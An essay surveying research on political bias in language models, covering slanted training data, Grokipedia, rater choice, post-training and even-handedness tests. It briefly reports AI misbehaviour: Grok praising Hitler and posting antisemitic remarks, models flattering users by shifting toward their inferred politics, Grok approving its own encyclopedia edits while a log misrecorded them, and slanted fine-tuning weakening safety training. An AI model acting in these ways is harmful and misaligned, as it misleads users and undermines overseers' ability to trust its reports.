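Feng and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire mostly moved in the direction of the text, though usually not far. Models trained on left-leaning text were also better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people and men.

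In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) produced much broader effects with much less text. They had an AI model write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and named no parties or politicians. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one set of answers at a time and asked it about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers moved an average of 0.186 to the right after training on the right-leaning set and 0.168 to the left after training on the left-leaning set. Training on just fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity-minded consultant, moved its answers 0.152 to the left.

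The "balanced" economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The answers may have leaned right without their makers noticing, or they may have been balanced and GPT-4.1 started out on the left. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it measures every change from the original model, not from an independent baseline.

Scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original after all the political training, but the models became more extreme. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this. On leading questions designed to elicit hard-right views, the extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after training on right-leaning economics. On questions designed to elicit hard-left views, it rose from 0.11 to 0.37 after training on left-leaning economics. The right-leaning training also raised the score on the hard-left questions,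 to 0.31, so some of the change may come from weakened safety training and not from ideology. Models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose "right" over "left" and "starboard" over "port".

The size of the shift depends on the model and how it is trained. The smaller open model Gemma 3 moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant text, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one remained significantly shifted on only two of ten topics. As in the experiment with news scripted by the Chinese government, the slanted text came at the end of training, which probably strengthened its effect. The model also went through that text four times.

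### Whether a model can infer what is missing

If training a model on answers about economics can change its views on policing, deleting one side's documents about policing may not remove that side's view from the model. People's opinions come in clusters, and a model that learns which opinions go together can guess the missing one from the others. It can also learn the view from the other side's documents, which quote it in order to attack it.

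The clearest evidence that models can fill gaps in their training text concerns facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, although no document had identified it. The researchers concluded that censoring a fact may fail if hints remain scattered through the training text.

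Filtering can still work. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did worse on questions about biological weapons, presumably because a laboratory procedure is harder to work out from hints than a city is from its distances to other places. Political views seem easier to infer, like the city. Someone who knows that a writer wants lower taxes, fewer regulations and a smaller state can guess the writer's opinion of a new welfare programme.

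None of these experiments removed a political view from a pretraining corpus and then looked for it in the trained model, so the guess remains untested. The difference between being able to state a view and tending to favour it also matters. A developer who drops 44% of the left-leaning documents wants to change what the model favours. If the model can then no longer present the left's case well, the developer has introduced a new failure of even-handedness.

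### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Elon Musk proposed correcting the training text instead of selecting it. On 20 June 2025, he announced that the next version of Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that his company xAI would then retrain Grok on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. He had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*).

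To rewrite training text, developers give a model each document with instructions for changing it. This can save a useful document that a filter would drop for one bad paragraph. But the model has to detect errors, and it was itself trained on uncorrected text. Its slant can also affect every document it rewrites, whereas the slants of a million human authors partly offset one another. Filtering at least leaves the remaining documents as their authors wrote them.

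Outsiders can inspect one part of the project, Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok that xAI launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. (Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 followed a change to its instructions, not a new training corpus.) *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles sampled derived from Wikipedia, with an average similarity of 90%. Grokipedia used a larger share of unreliable sources than Wikipedia and cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, although the reliability ratings came partly from Wikipedia's own editors. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) nevertheless credits it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

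*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of American politicians. A classifier scored each sentence by the estimated probability that its author supports conservatives minus the estimated probability that its author supports liberals. By this measure, 89% of Republicans' biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies did not shift on average. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, whereas Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

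For members of Congress, Koch and Posztos related the change to ideology, using a score based on votes that runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative:

$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{ideology}.$$

A Republican at 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, a Democrat at −0.3 doesn't move, and a Democrat at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party, perhaps because Grok writes about politicians as their supporters would. That explains the slope, but the constant also matters, since a politician in the middle moves right by 0.067. Whether this is a new bias or the correction of an old one depends on whether Wikipedia was neutral. Koch and Posztos add that their classifier can't distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes someone who has taken one.

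Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four AI models to rate each encyclopedia's articles separately, using articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, and all four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. They judged that Grokipedia favoured the economic right and Wikipedia favoured social liberals. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is more trustworthy than the percentages, because Claude called only 25% of the articles neutral while the Chinese model DeepSeek called 86.9% neutral.

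An encyclopedia maintained by one model also depends on that model's owner. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Grok was proposing most of the edits to Grokipedia and approving them itself. From 24 April it stopped handling edits, and xAI gave no public explanation. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found about 13,000 suggestions waiting and a log that listed some accepted edits as rejected. By the end of September Grok was processing suggestions again, according to *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), on the Turkish site CHIP Online. The lapse matters beyond Grokipedia's own readers because other AI systems use the site as a source. DiResta and Robertson give an estimate that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March, compared with about 25 million times for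 Wikipedia.

### Training on the rewritten text

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) came close to testing Musk's idea on a small scale. They trained copies of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles. Simulated users with left-wing or right-wing values then argued with each copy for five turns, and AI judges recorded whether the copy accepted their arguments.

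| Model | Left-wing users' advantage after Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B (larger) | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

The figures are differences in how often the model accepted an argument, adjusted for factors such as the position defended and how expert the user sounded. By the standard of equal receptiveness, training on Grokipedia made the larger model almost perfectly balanced. This result is the best evidence so far for Musk's side of the debate, because it suggests that rewritten text can remove a lean towards left-wing users.

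The change overcorrected in the smaller model, which became especially receptive to users on the radical right. Elbouanani and colleagues don't report whether the models became less accurate or worse at other tasks, which matters given Grokipedia's sources. The two encyclopedias also differ in length and style, so the political content may not explain the whole shift.

Musk's plan implies that a model learns from its own output, which may have odd effects when repeated. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, started with tweets by US senators, trained models to write more of them, and trained new models on the growing mixture for 20 rounds. Strong leanings in either direction weakened as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones, but a moderate left lean grew and a moderate right lean turned into a left one. The models were tiny by current standards, and they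 wrote new tweets instead of correcting old documents. Still, a developer who retrains a model on rewritten text should measure the model's political lean after every round.

### A curated body of facts

Some conservatives think both filtering and Grokipedia miss the problem. In *Trump and Elon want TRUTH online. AI feeds on bias*, published in the conservative outlet The Blaze, former technology worker Pasha Kamyshev rejects the belief that removing developers' safety training would reveal an objective model. He thinks developers do push models to the left, but that most of the slant comes from the training text. He proposes that people gather and curate a body of true facts for models to learn from.

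Kamyshev describes a process in which government agencies and large companies publish detailed, machine-readable tables, scientists analyse them, journalists explain the findings to educated readers, and wikis and social media spread the results. He wants people to do the writing, because Grokipedia depends on Wikipedia for much of its material and a model trained on its own text may deteriorate. He also wants to pay the writers, since an organisation with money can easily outwork unpaid volunteers.

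His diagnosis agrees with that of the digital-rights groups who deny that an unaltered baseline exists, but part of his evidence is weak. He infers Reddit's influence from its place at the top of a list of the websites chatbots cite most, but citations show what a chatbot looks up when answering, not what it was trained on.

Better public data would help people of any politics and give developers more reliable training data than forum posts. But someone must choose which tables to publish and explain. Kamyshev writes that crime, immigration and spending statistics are "almost always politically helpful to the broader right". A progressive could assemble equally accurate tables on wages, pollution and medical debt. A model trained on either collection could get every number right and still lean left or right, because it would have learned to emphasize the statistics that collection included.

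The facts would also be a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of words, so developers would have to give them heavy weight or have the model consult them when it answers. And somebody would have to settle disputes about which facts to include. Kamyshev suggests an organisation that is "not technically part of the government" but has its endorsement. He is presumably thinking of a government he trusts, but its successor could endorse a different organisation. China already has rules on what training data may contain.

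## Shaping political behaviour after pretraining

Developers who want to change a model's politics usually do it after pretraining instead of changing the corpus. Pretraining a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so a developer who dislikes the effect of a new filter can't easily try another. In post-training, the developer can train a copy of the base model on a few thousand examples, test it, and start again if the results are poor. Post-training also gives more direct control over how a model discusses a topic such as immigration, because example answers show it what to say, while a filter changes what it knows.

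Values also enter through the people who rate the model's answers. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), developers have the model write four to nine answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and people rank the answers from best to worst. Some developers also filter replies before users see them, so outsiders trying to trace a slant have one more possible source to rule out.

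### Who rates the answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much the choice of raters matters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and men rated them less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on each group's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.5 points more than training on men's.

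The method of combining the ratings mattered more. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points when Ali and colleagues kept every rating, including contradictory ones, by 15.8 when they used the majority's verdict on each answer, and by 3.9 when they used only unanimous verdicts. The last figure may be low because raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, which left little data. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it also leaves one number per answer, so majority voting probably does worse because it ignores how strongly the minority objected. A developer who hires equal numbers of liberals and conservatives could therefore lose much of the benefit by letting the majority decide each answer's rating.

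Party labels also predict a rater's judgments only roughly. Liberals agreed with one another about toxicity at 0.39 and conservatives at 0.33, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) describes models trained separately on Republicans', Democrats' and independents' labels for reactions to LGBTQ+ news. The models agreed with one another more than the people had, but their outputs still reflected the raters' politics. Both experiments concern gender and sexuality, so they don't show how far raters would tilt a model's answers about taxes.

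Raters also respond to their instructions, or to what they think the instructions mean. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, suggests that some may rate answers according to what they believe their employer expects. A model could then acquire a political lean that no one at the company asked for, and hiring different raters might not remove it.

### Whether post-training creates the lean

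*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* places models on the same scale as respondents to a large American election survey. After post-training, three models scored well to the left of their base versions, at about −2.75 on the 2022 questions. The average strong Democrat scored −3.06. The paper concludes that post-training either introduces the left lean or greatly amplifies it.

Ceron and colleagues give pretraining a larger role. In their revised audit, the base version of OLMo 3 already took the same side as the later versions on all eight policies. Training on example answers raised the correlation between the model's stances and those in its training text only from about 0.91 to 0.96. On five of the eight policies, however, the stances in the example answers were stronger than those in the pretraining text. Both findings are consistent with a model learning which side to take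 during pretraining and taking it more strongly after later training.

Comparisons between base models and chatbots are shaky because base models are hard to question. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chatbots and five base models. Most of the chatbots scored left of centre and the base models scored near the middle, but 42% of the base models' replies were unusable. When Rozado checked how software had interpreted the rest, he agreed with it only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chatbots. A base model that leaned left but answered incoherently would have looked centrist. In 2025 Rozado added three non-quiz measures, such as how closely a model's wording resembles each party's speeches in Congress. On these, the base models leaned mildly left, though less than the chatbots. Post-training therefore probably strengthens an existing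 lean, but nobody has measured well by how much.

Some of the strengthening may have causes other than political instructions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training on ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions changed models' scores on political quizzes. Developers also train models on answers written by other models. Rozado suggests that ChatGPT's lean may have spread this way, though he doubts it explains every model he tested.

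Post-training may also make models shift towards a user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the questioner was a conservative Republican. The models that initially leaned furthest left moved the most, with a correlation of 0.80. This correlation is weak evidence of flattery, because there were only six models and the ones furthest left had the most room to move right. The shift itself still matters, because retraining a model to give centrist answers by default may not change its tendency to please users.

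### Truthfulness and the left

Developers also train models to be truthful, which might push the models left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which learn to score answers as raters would. They collected 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

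Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones. They combined four collections of facts, covering science, encyclopedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, with base models of three sizes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern in chatbots. Larger models sided more with left-leaning parties when answering questions from a German voting-advice tool.

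Political content in the collections can't explain much of the result. It made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training. They also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model might penalise the word. They trained a very simple model that used only short runs of words, and it reproduced the lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three collections.

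The test itself is another possible cause. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the statements for both sides and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like textbook facts. Fulay and colleagues warn that generated statements can introduce bias, but they do not settle on a cause.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain why truth-trained reward models lean left. If they did so only because the left is right more often, they should favour the left most where the facts are clearest. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general preference and an adjustment for each topic, which add up to the preference on that topic. The left-leaning statement had an advantage of 0.23 on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change, even though scientists agree far more about the causes of climate change than about the merits of unions. The right-leaning statement had an advantage of 0.15 on the death penalty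 and 0.03 on taxes. A better test would use claims that researchers can check. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a model predicts the effect of an economic policy, users may take the answer for a summary of the evidence even if it partly reflects the model's ideology.

### Whether a left lean is inevitable

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, the philosopher Hagendorff (2025) argues that developers can't make a model harmless and honest without making it lean left. Liberals stress avoiding harm and treating people fairly, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which he says developers' rules leave out. An honest model will also follow expert opinion on climate change and vaccines, and people on the far right reject that opinion more often. He concludes that researchers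 who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against safe AI.

Hagendorff is right about some cases. A model that corrects false claims about vaccines will annoy whichever side makes more of them, and it shouldn't stop for that reason. But opponents of abortion also believe they are preventing harm, so an instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle whose view the model should take. Accepting that people are warming the planet doesn't commit anyone to a carbon tax either. And if the lean comes partly from leaving out values such as loyalty and authority, developers could add them, so the lean he defends is a choice rather than a necessity, even if he might dislike the resulting model.

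Rozado showed how easily a developer can make a different choice. He trained three copies of GPT-3.5 on political text:

| Model | Sources, besides AI-written answers | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, left-leaning authors | 7.6 million tokens |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, right-leaning authors | 6.8 million tokens |
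| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank and a book that try to combine both sides' views | 17.1 million tokens |

On the quizzes, the first model moved left and the second moved right, as intended, and the third came out near the centre. The training used very little text compared with pretraining. OLMo 3's pretraining corpus has about six trillion tokens, roughly 800,000 times as many as were used to train LeftWingGPT.

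Rozado infers that the lean "is not inevitable". This counters the claim that language models must lean left, but it doesn't refute Hagendorff, because Rozado didn't test whether RightWingGPT stayed as accurate and harmless as the original. This is worth checking because GPT-4.1 gave more extreme answers after Graham and colleagues trained it on slanted economics. The change may also be shallower than the quizzes suggest. In Rozado's later comparison with speeches in Congress, RightWingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones.

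Cheap retraining helps people who want to install a slant as much as people who want to remove one. A campaign that can retrain a model needs only a few thousand pages of its own literature to give it a slant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Anthropic uses its behaviour specification, the constitution, at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training examples. One clause about politics can therefore shape many answers that nobody at the company reads.

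OpenAI added much of the Model Spec's current language on controversial topics in 2025. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints* quotes two of the spec's rules. The model must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda" of its own, and it should not avoid topics in a way that, repeated at scale, "may shut out some viewpoints from public life". Under the second rule, silence can be a form of bias. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules' levels of authority. "Assume an objective point of view" is a user-level rule, so a user can override it by asking for a one-sided essay. The ban on helping with targeted political manipulation ranks higher, and users can't waive it.

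Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people on all sides of a political divide. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. In a separate post on even-handedness, Anthropic says it wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair and trustworthy.

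The two documents would often lead to the same answer. A model that followed either one would respond to a question about abortion by explaining the main positions without campaigning for any of them. The documents differ more in emphasis. OpenAI's rules focus most on preventing a model from withholding other people's views, while Anthropic's focus most on preventing it from volunteering its own. Both leave the model to judge which questions are contested. A real civil servant can look to the law or an elected minister for guidance on that, while a chatbot depends on its training and a company's rules, even if OpenAI invites public comment on its draft. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it "either naive or disingenuous" to imply that a model can supply important context without controversy.

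### Training a model to treat both sides alike

A company can write a rule for its model, and the model may still not follow it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from May 2026. Asked to attack Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, but it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a narrower critique. Neither reply looks especially partisan on its own, so the bias shows only when someone compares them.

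Their training method uses two sets of about 500 prompts. On one set, an AI judge rewards the model simply for being helpful. On the other, it also judges how the answer frames the topic. For each topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The judge then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between them, and an answer at the midpoint, 3, earns the most. The reward on this set is a product,

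$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{help}}.$$

The reward for balance is multiplied by the reward for helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced answer that contains nothing useful scores zero. If the two were added, that answer would still receive some reward. A model rewarded only for helpfulness could learn to push whatever opinion the user asks for, while rewarding only balance could teach it to hedge about everything.

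Phan and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and compared it with much larger ones. A different AI judge, GPT-5.5, scored how evenly each model framed 50 pairs of opposing topics and how much help it gave:

| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
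| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's public system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The last two rows show the limits of a system prompt. Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness made Claude's framing more balanced but its answers less helpful by about the same amount. Training improved both balance and helpfulness in Qwen. It also raised Qwen's score on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses different prompts, from 82% to 98%.

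Training for equal treatment moved Qwen's own policy preferences much less. On a scale that put a simulated Kamala Harris at −9.6 and a simulated Mitt Romney at +9.5, Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0. A user who asked it to choose between two policies would still often get the left-leaning one.

The method also depends on the two answers that mark the ends of the scale. If Gemini writes a mild left-leaning answer and a fierce right-leaning one, the midpoint will lie to the right of centre, and the model will learn to treat that as balance. Phan and colleagues checked for such asymmetries but haven't tried answers written by people. The midpoint can also be the wrong target. The paper's topics include Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, paired with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and some readers will object that a fair account needn't be equally warm towards both men.

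In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues address the different problem of training a model when all the available feedback is biased. Their method is to label the bias. They had Claude write answers in four editorial styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and trained a small Llama model on them, with each answer labelled by style. They then gave the model a label it had not seen in training, "UNBIASED", hoping it had learned what the labels meant and could extend the pattern.

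The labels partly worked. The model trained with them treated both sides alike in 64.8% of paired requests, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same answers without labels. A third model, trained with the labels shuffled, scored 49.4%, so the extra words alone didn't help. The original Llama, which had no slanted training, scored 82.0%, so the labels undid a little under half of the damage. Developers should therefore avoid slanted examples where they can, and keep the labels for cases such as human ratings, where some bias is bound to get in. The scores came from an AI judge in the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, and Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

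### Three corrections in public

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics", and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that refusals on such topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. A lower refusal rate helps people whose questions the old model refused, but it doesn't show that the answers are balanced. Meta also reported that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3, which is more relevant to the complaint about political lean.

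Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios that the change was a "blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. Meta's motive doesn't show whether the model improved. GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ rights group, objected more specifically that Llama 4 was bringing up conversion therapy, which the major medical organisations condemn. If Llama presented support for the therapy as one reasonable view among several, Meta had reduced one bias by creating a false balance.

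Google and xAI had worse results, from corrections in opposite directions. Google had tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people in its pictures, because image generators tend to draw doctors as white men. In February 2024 users found that it also drew Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and said its tuning had not accounted for prompts where a range made no sense. In July 2025, days after xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted the posts and removed the instruction. It later mostly blamed other instructions, which had told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

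Grok's failure was morally far worse than Gemini's, since it abused real people while Gemini's pictures were mostly absurd, but the engineering mistake was similar. Each company wrote a general instruction to correct a particular fault, which was stock images of white professionals for Gemini and timid answers for Grok. The model then applied the instruction to cases the company hadn't considered. Diversity is a reasonable default for a picture of a doctor but not for one of a German soldier in 1943, and matching a user's tone is usually harmless but not when the user is a neo-Nazi. Both companies could have found these problems before release by testing a few dozen historical prompts or extremist posts.

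## Testing whether a model is even-handed

Gemini's images of Black founding fathers and Grok's praise of Hitler were clearly wrong, even without a definition of bias. Subtler leans are harder to test for. Testers have to decide what to ask, how to score the answers and which score counts as unbiased, which means choosing a baseline even if they don't call it that.

### Political questionnaires

Many researchers test models with a quiz written for people. The popular Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree, strongly or not, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The baseline for even-handedness is the centre of those axes, which depends on which statements the quiz's makers picked.

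*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had used the Political Compass test on language models. Ten of them had told the model to pick one of the options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models tested in the paper never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 presented arguments for both sides. Many people would call those replies neutral, but the test can't score them.

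Forced answers were unstable. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz. They also had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model write blog posts and opinion pieces about the statements. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the written pieces. No statement showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. If so, a quiz with mostly left-wing statements would make a model look more left-wing than it is.

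*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites evidence that different quizzes agree on the direction of the lean. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings of the question. A quiz is therefore reasonable evidence of which way a model leans when it has to choose, but poor evidence of how far it leans. The models in these experiments date from 2023, so anyone quoting a quiz score for a current model should repeat the rewording test.

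A single left-right score can also hide differences. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open ones, and they recommend measuring several dimensions.

### The language of Congress

Rozado avoids asking for opinions by comparing a model's vocabulary with that of American legislators. He took speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022 and found the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party, such as "minimum wage" for Democrats and "job creators" for Republicans. He then had each model write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, about 5,000 texts in all, and counted the phrases. The score is

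$$\text{score} = \text{JSD}(M, D) - \text{JSD}(M, R),$$

where $M$, $D$ and $R$ are the proportions in which the model, the Democrats and the Republicans use the phrases. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. It is the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the midpoint between them. A negative score means that the model sounds more like a Democrat.

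Suppose the two phrases above were the only ones counted, and Democrats used "minimum wage" 80% of the time, Republicans 20% and the model 60%. The model's divergence is about 0.024 from the Democrats and 0.086 from the Republicans, so its score is −0.062. All 20 chat models in Rozado's study had negative scores.

To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' bias by AllSides, a media-rating organisation. That is good evidence that the method puts outlets in roughly the right order, but not that zero is neutral, because the correlation would be the same if every outlet's score moved left by the same amount. Rozado suspects that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". If so, a model with no political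 lean would still get a Democratic score. A tester could look for a better zero point by having equal numbers of Democratic and Republican voters answer the same prompts and scoring their writing.

### Mirrored requests

Testers can also ignore the model's own opinions and compare the help it gives each side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes requests from opposing perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican health policy, and an even-handed model would treat both equally. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and summaries of evidence.

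Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair passes if both answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. These were the results in November 2025:

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
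| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as similar. It also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views (46% for Opus 4.1, 34% for Grok 4) and how often models refused (5% for Opus 4.1, almost never for Grok 4). Acknowledging opposing views more often isn't always better, because someone who asks for a campaign speech may not want the opponent's case in it.

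Later Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. That is about 23 uneven pairs instead of 69. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. In the pages it retrieved, the site found no mention of the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error. Its own test used 36 pairs of mirrored prompts and a judge from outside Anthropic, which passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to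 36 of them. That sample is too small to confirm or refute the 99% score, since even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

A high score on one set of mirrored requests may not carry over to another. Before Phan and colleagues retrained it, a small Qwen model did far better on Anthropic's test than on their own stricter test of framing. Even scores from the same prompts can't always be compared. Before any slanted training, the small Llama used by Harris and colleagues scored higher than the newer Llama 4 on Anthropic's prompts, but they used a different grader and told the model to be unbiased. Anthropic's test is also mostly about American politics, and it uses only single short requests, so it can't detect a model that starts out fair but drifts towards one side during a long conversation.

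### Sorting bias by type

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scores every answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The standard for an unbiased answer is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company illustrated with reference answers.

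The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers scored above zero. The breakdown by fault is more useful to a developer than the total, since a model that volunteers opinions needs different retraining from one that leaves out half the arguments.

Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. The models may have a political lean, but the difference could also come from the questions. In OpenAI's examples about the border, the liberal question mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion and proposes using the military. Someone has to judge whether the two are equally provocative.

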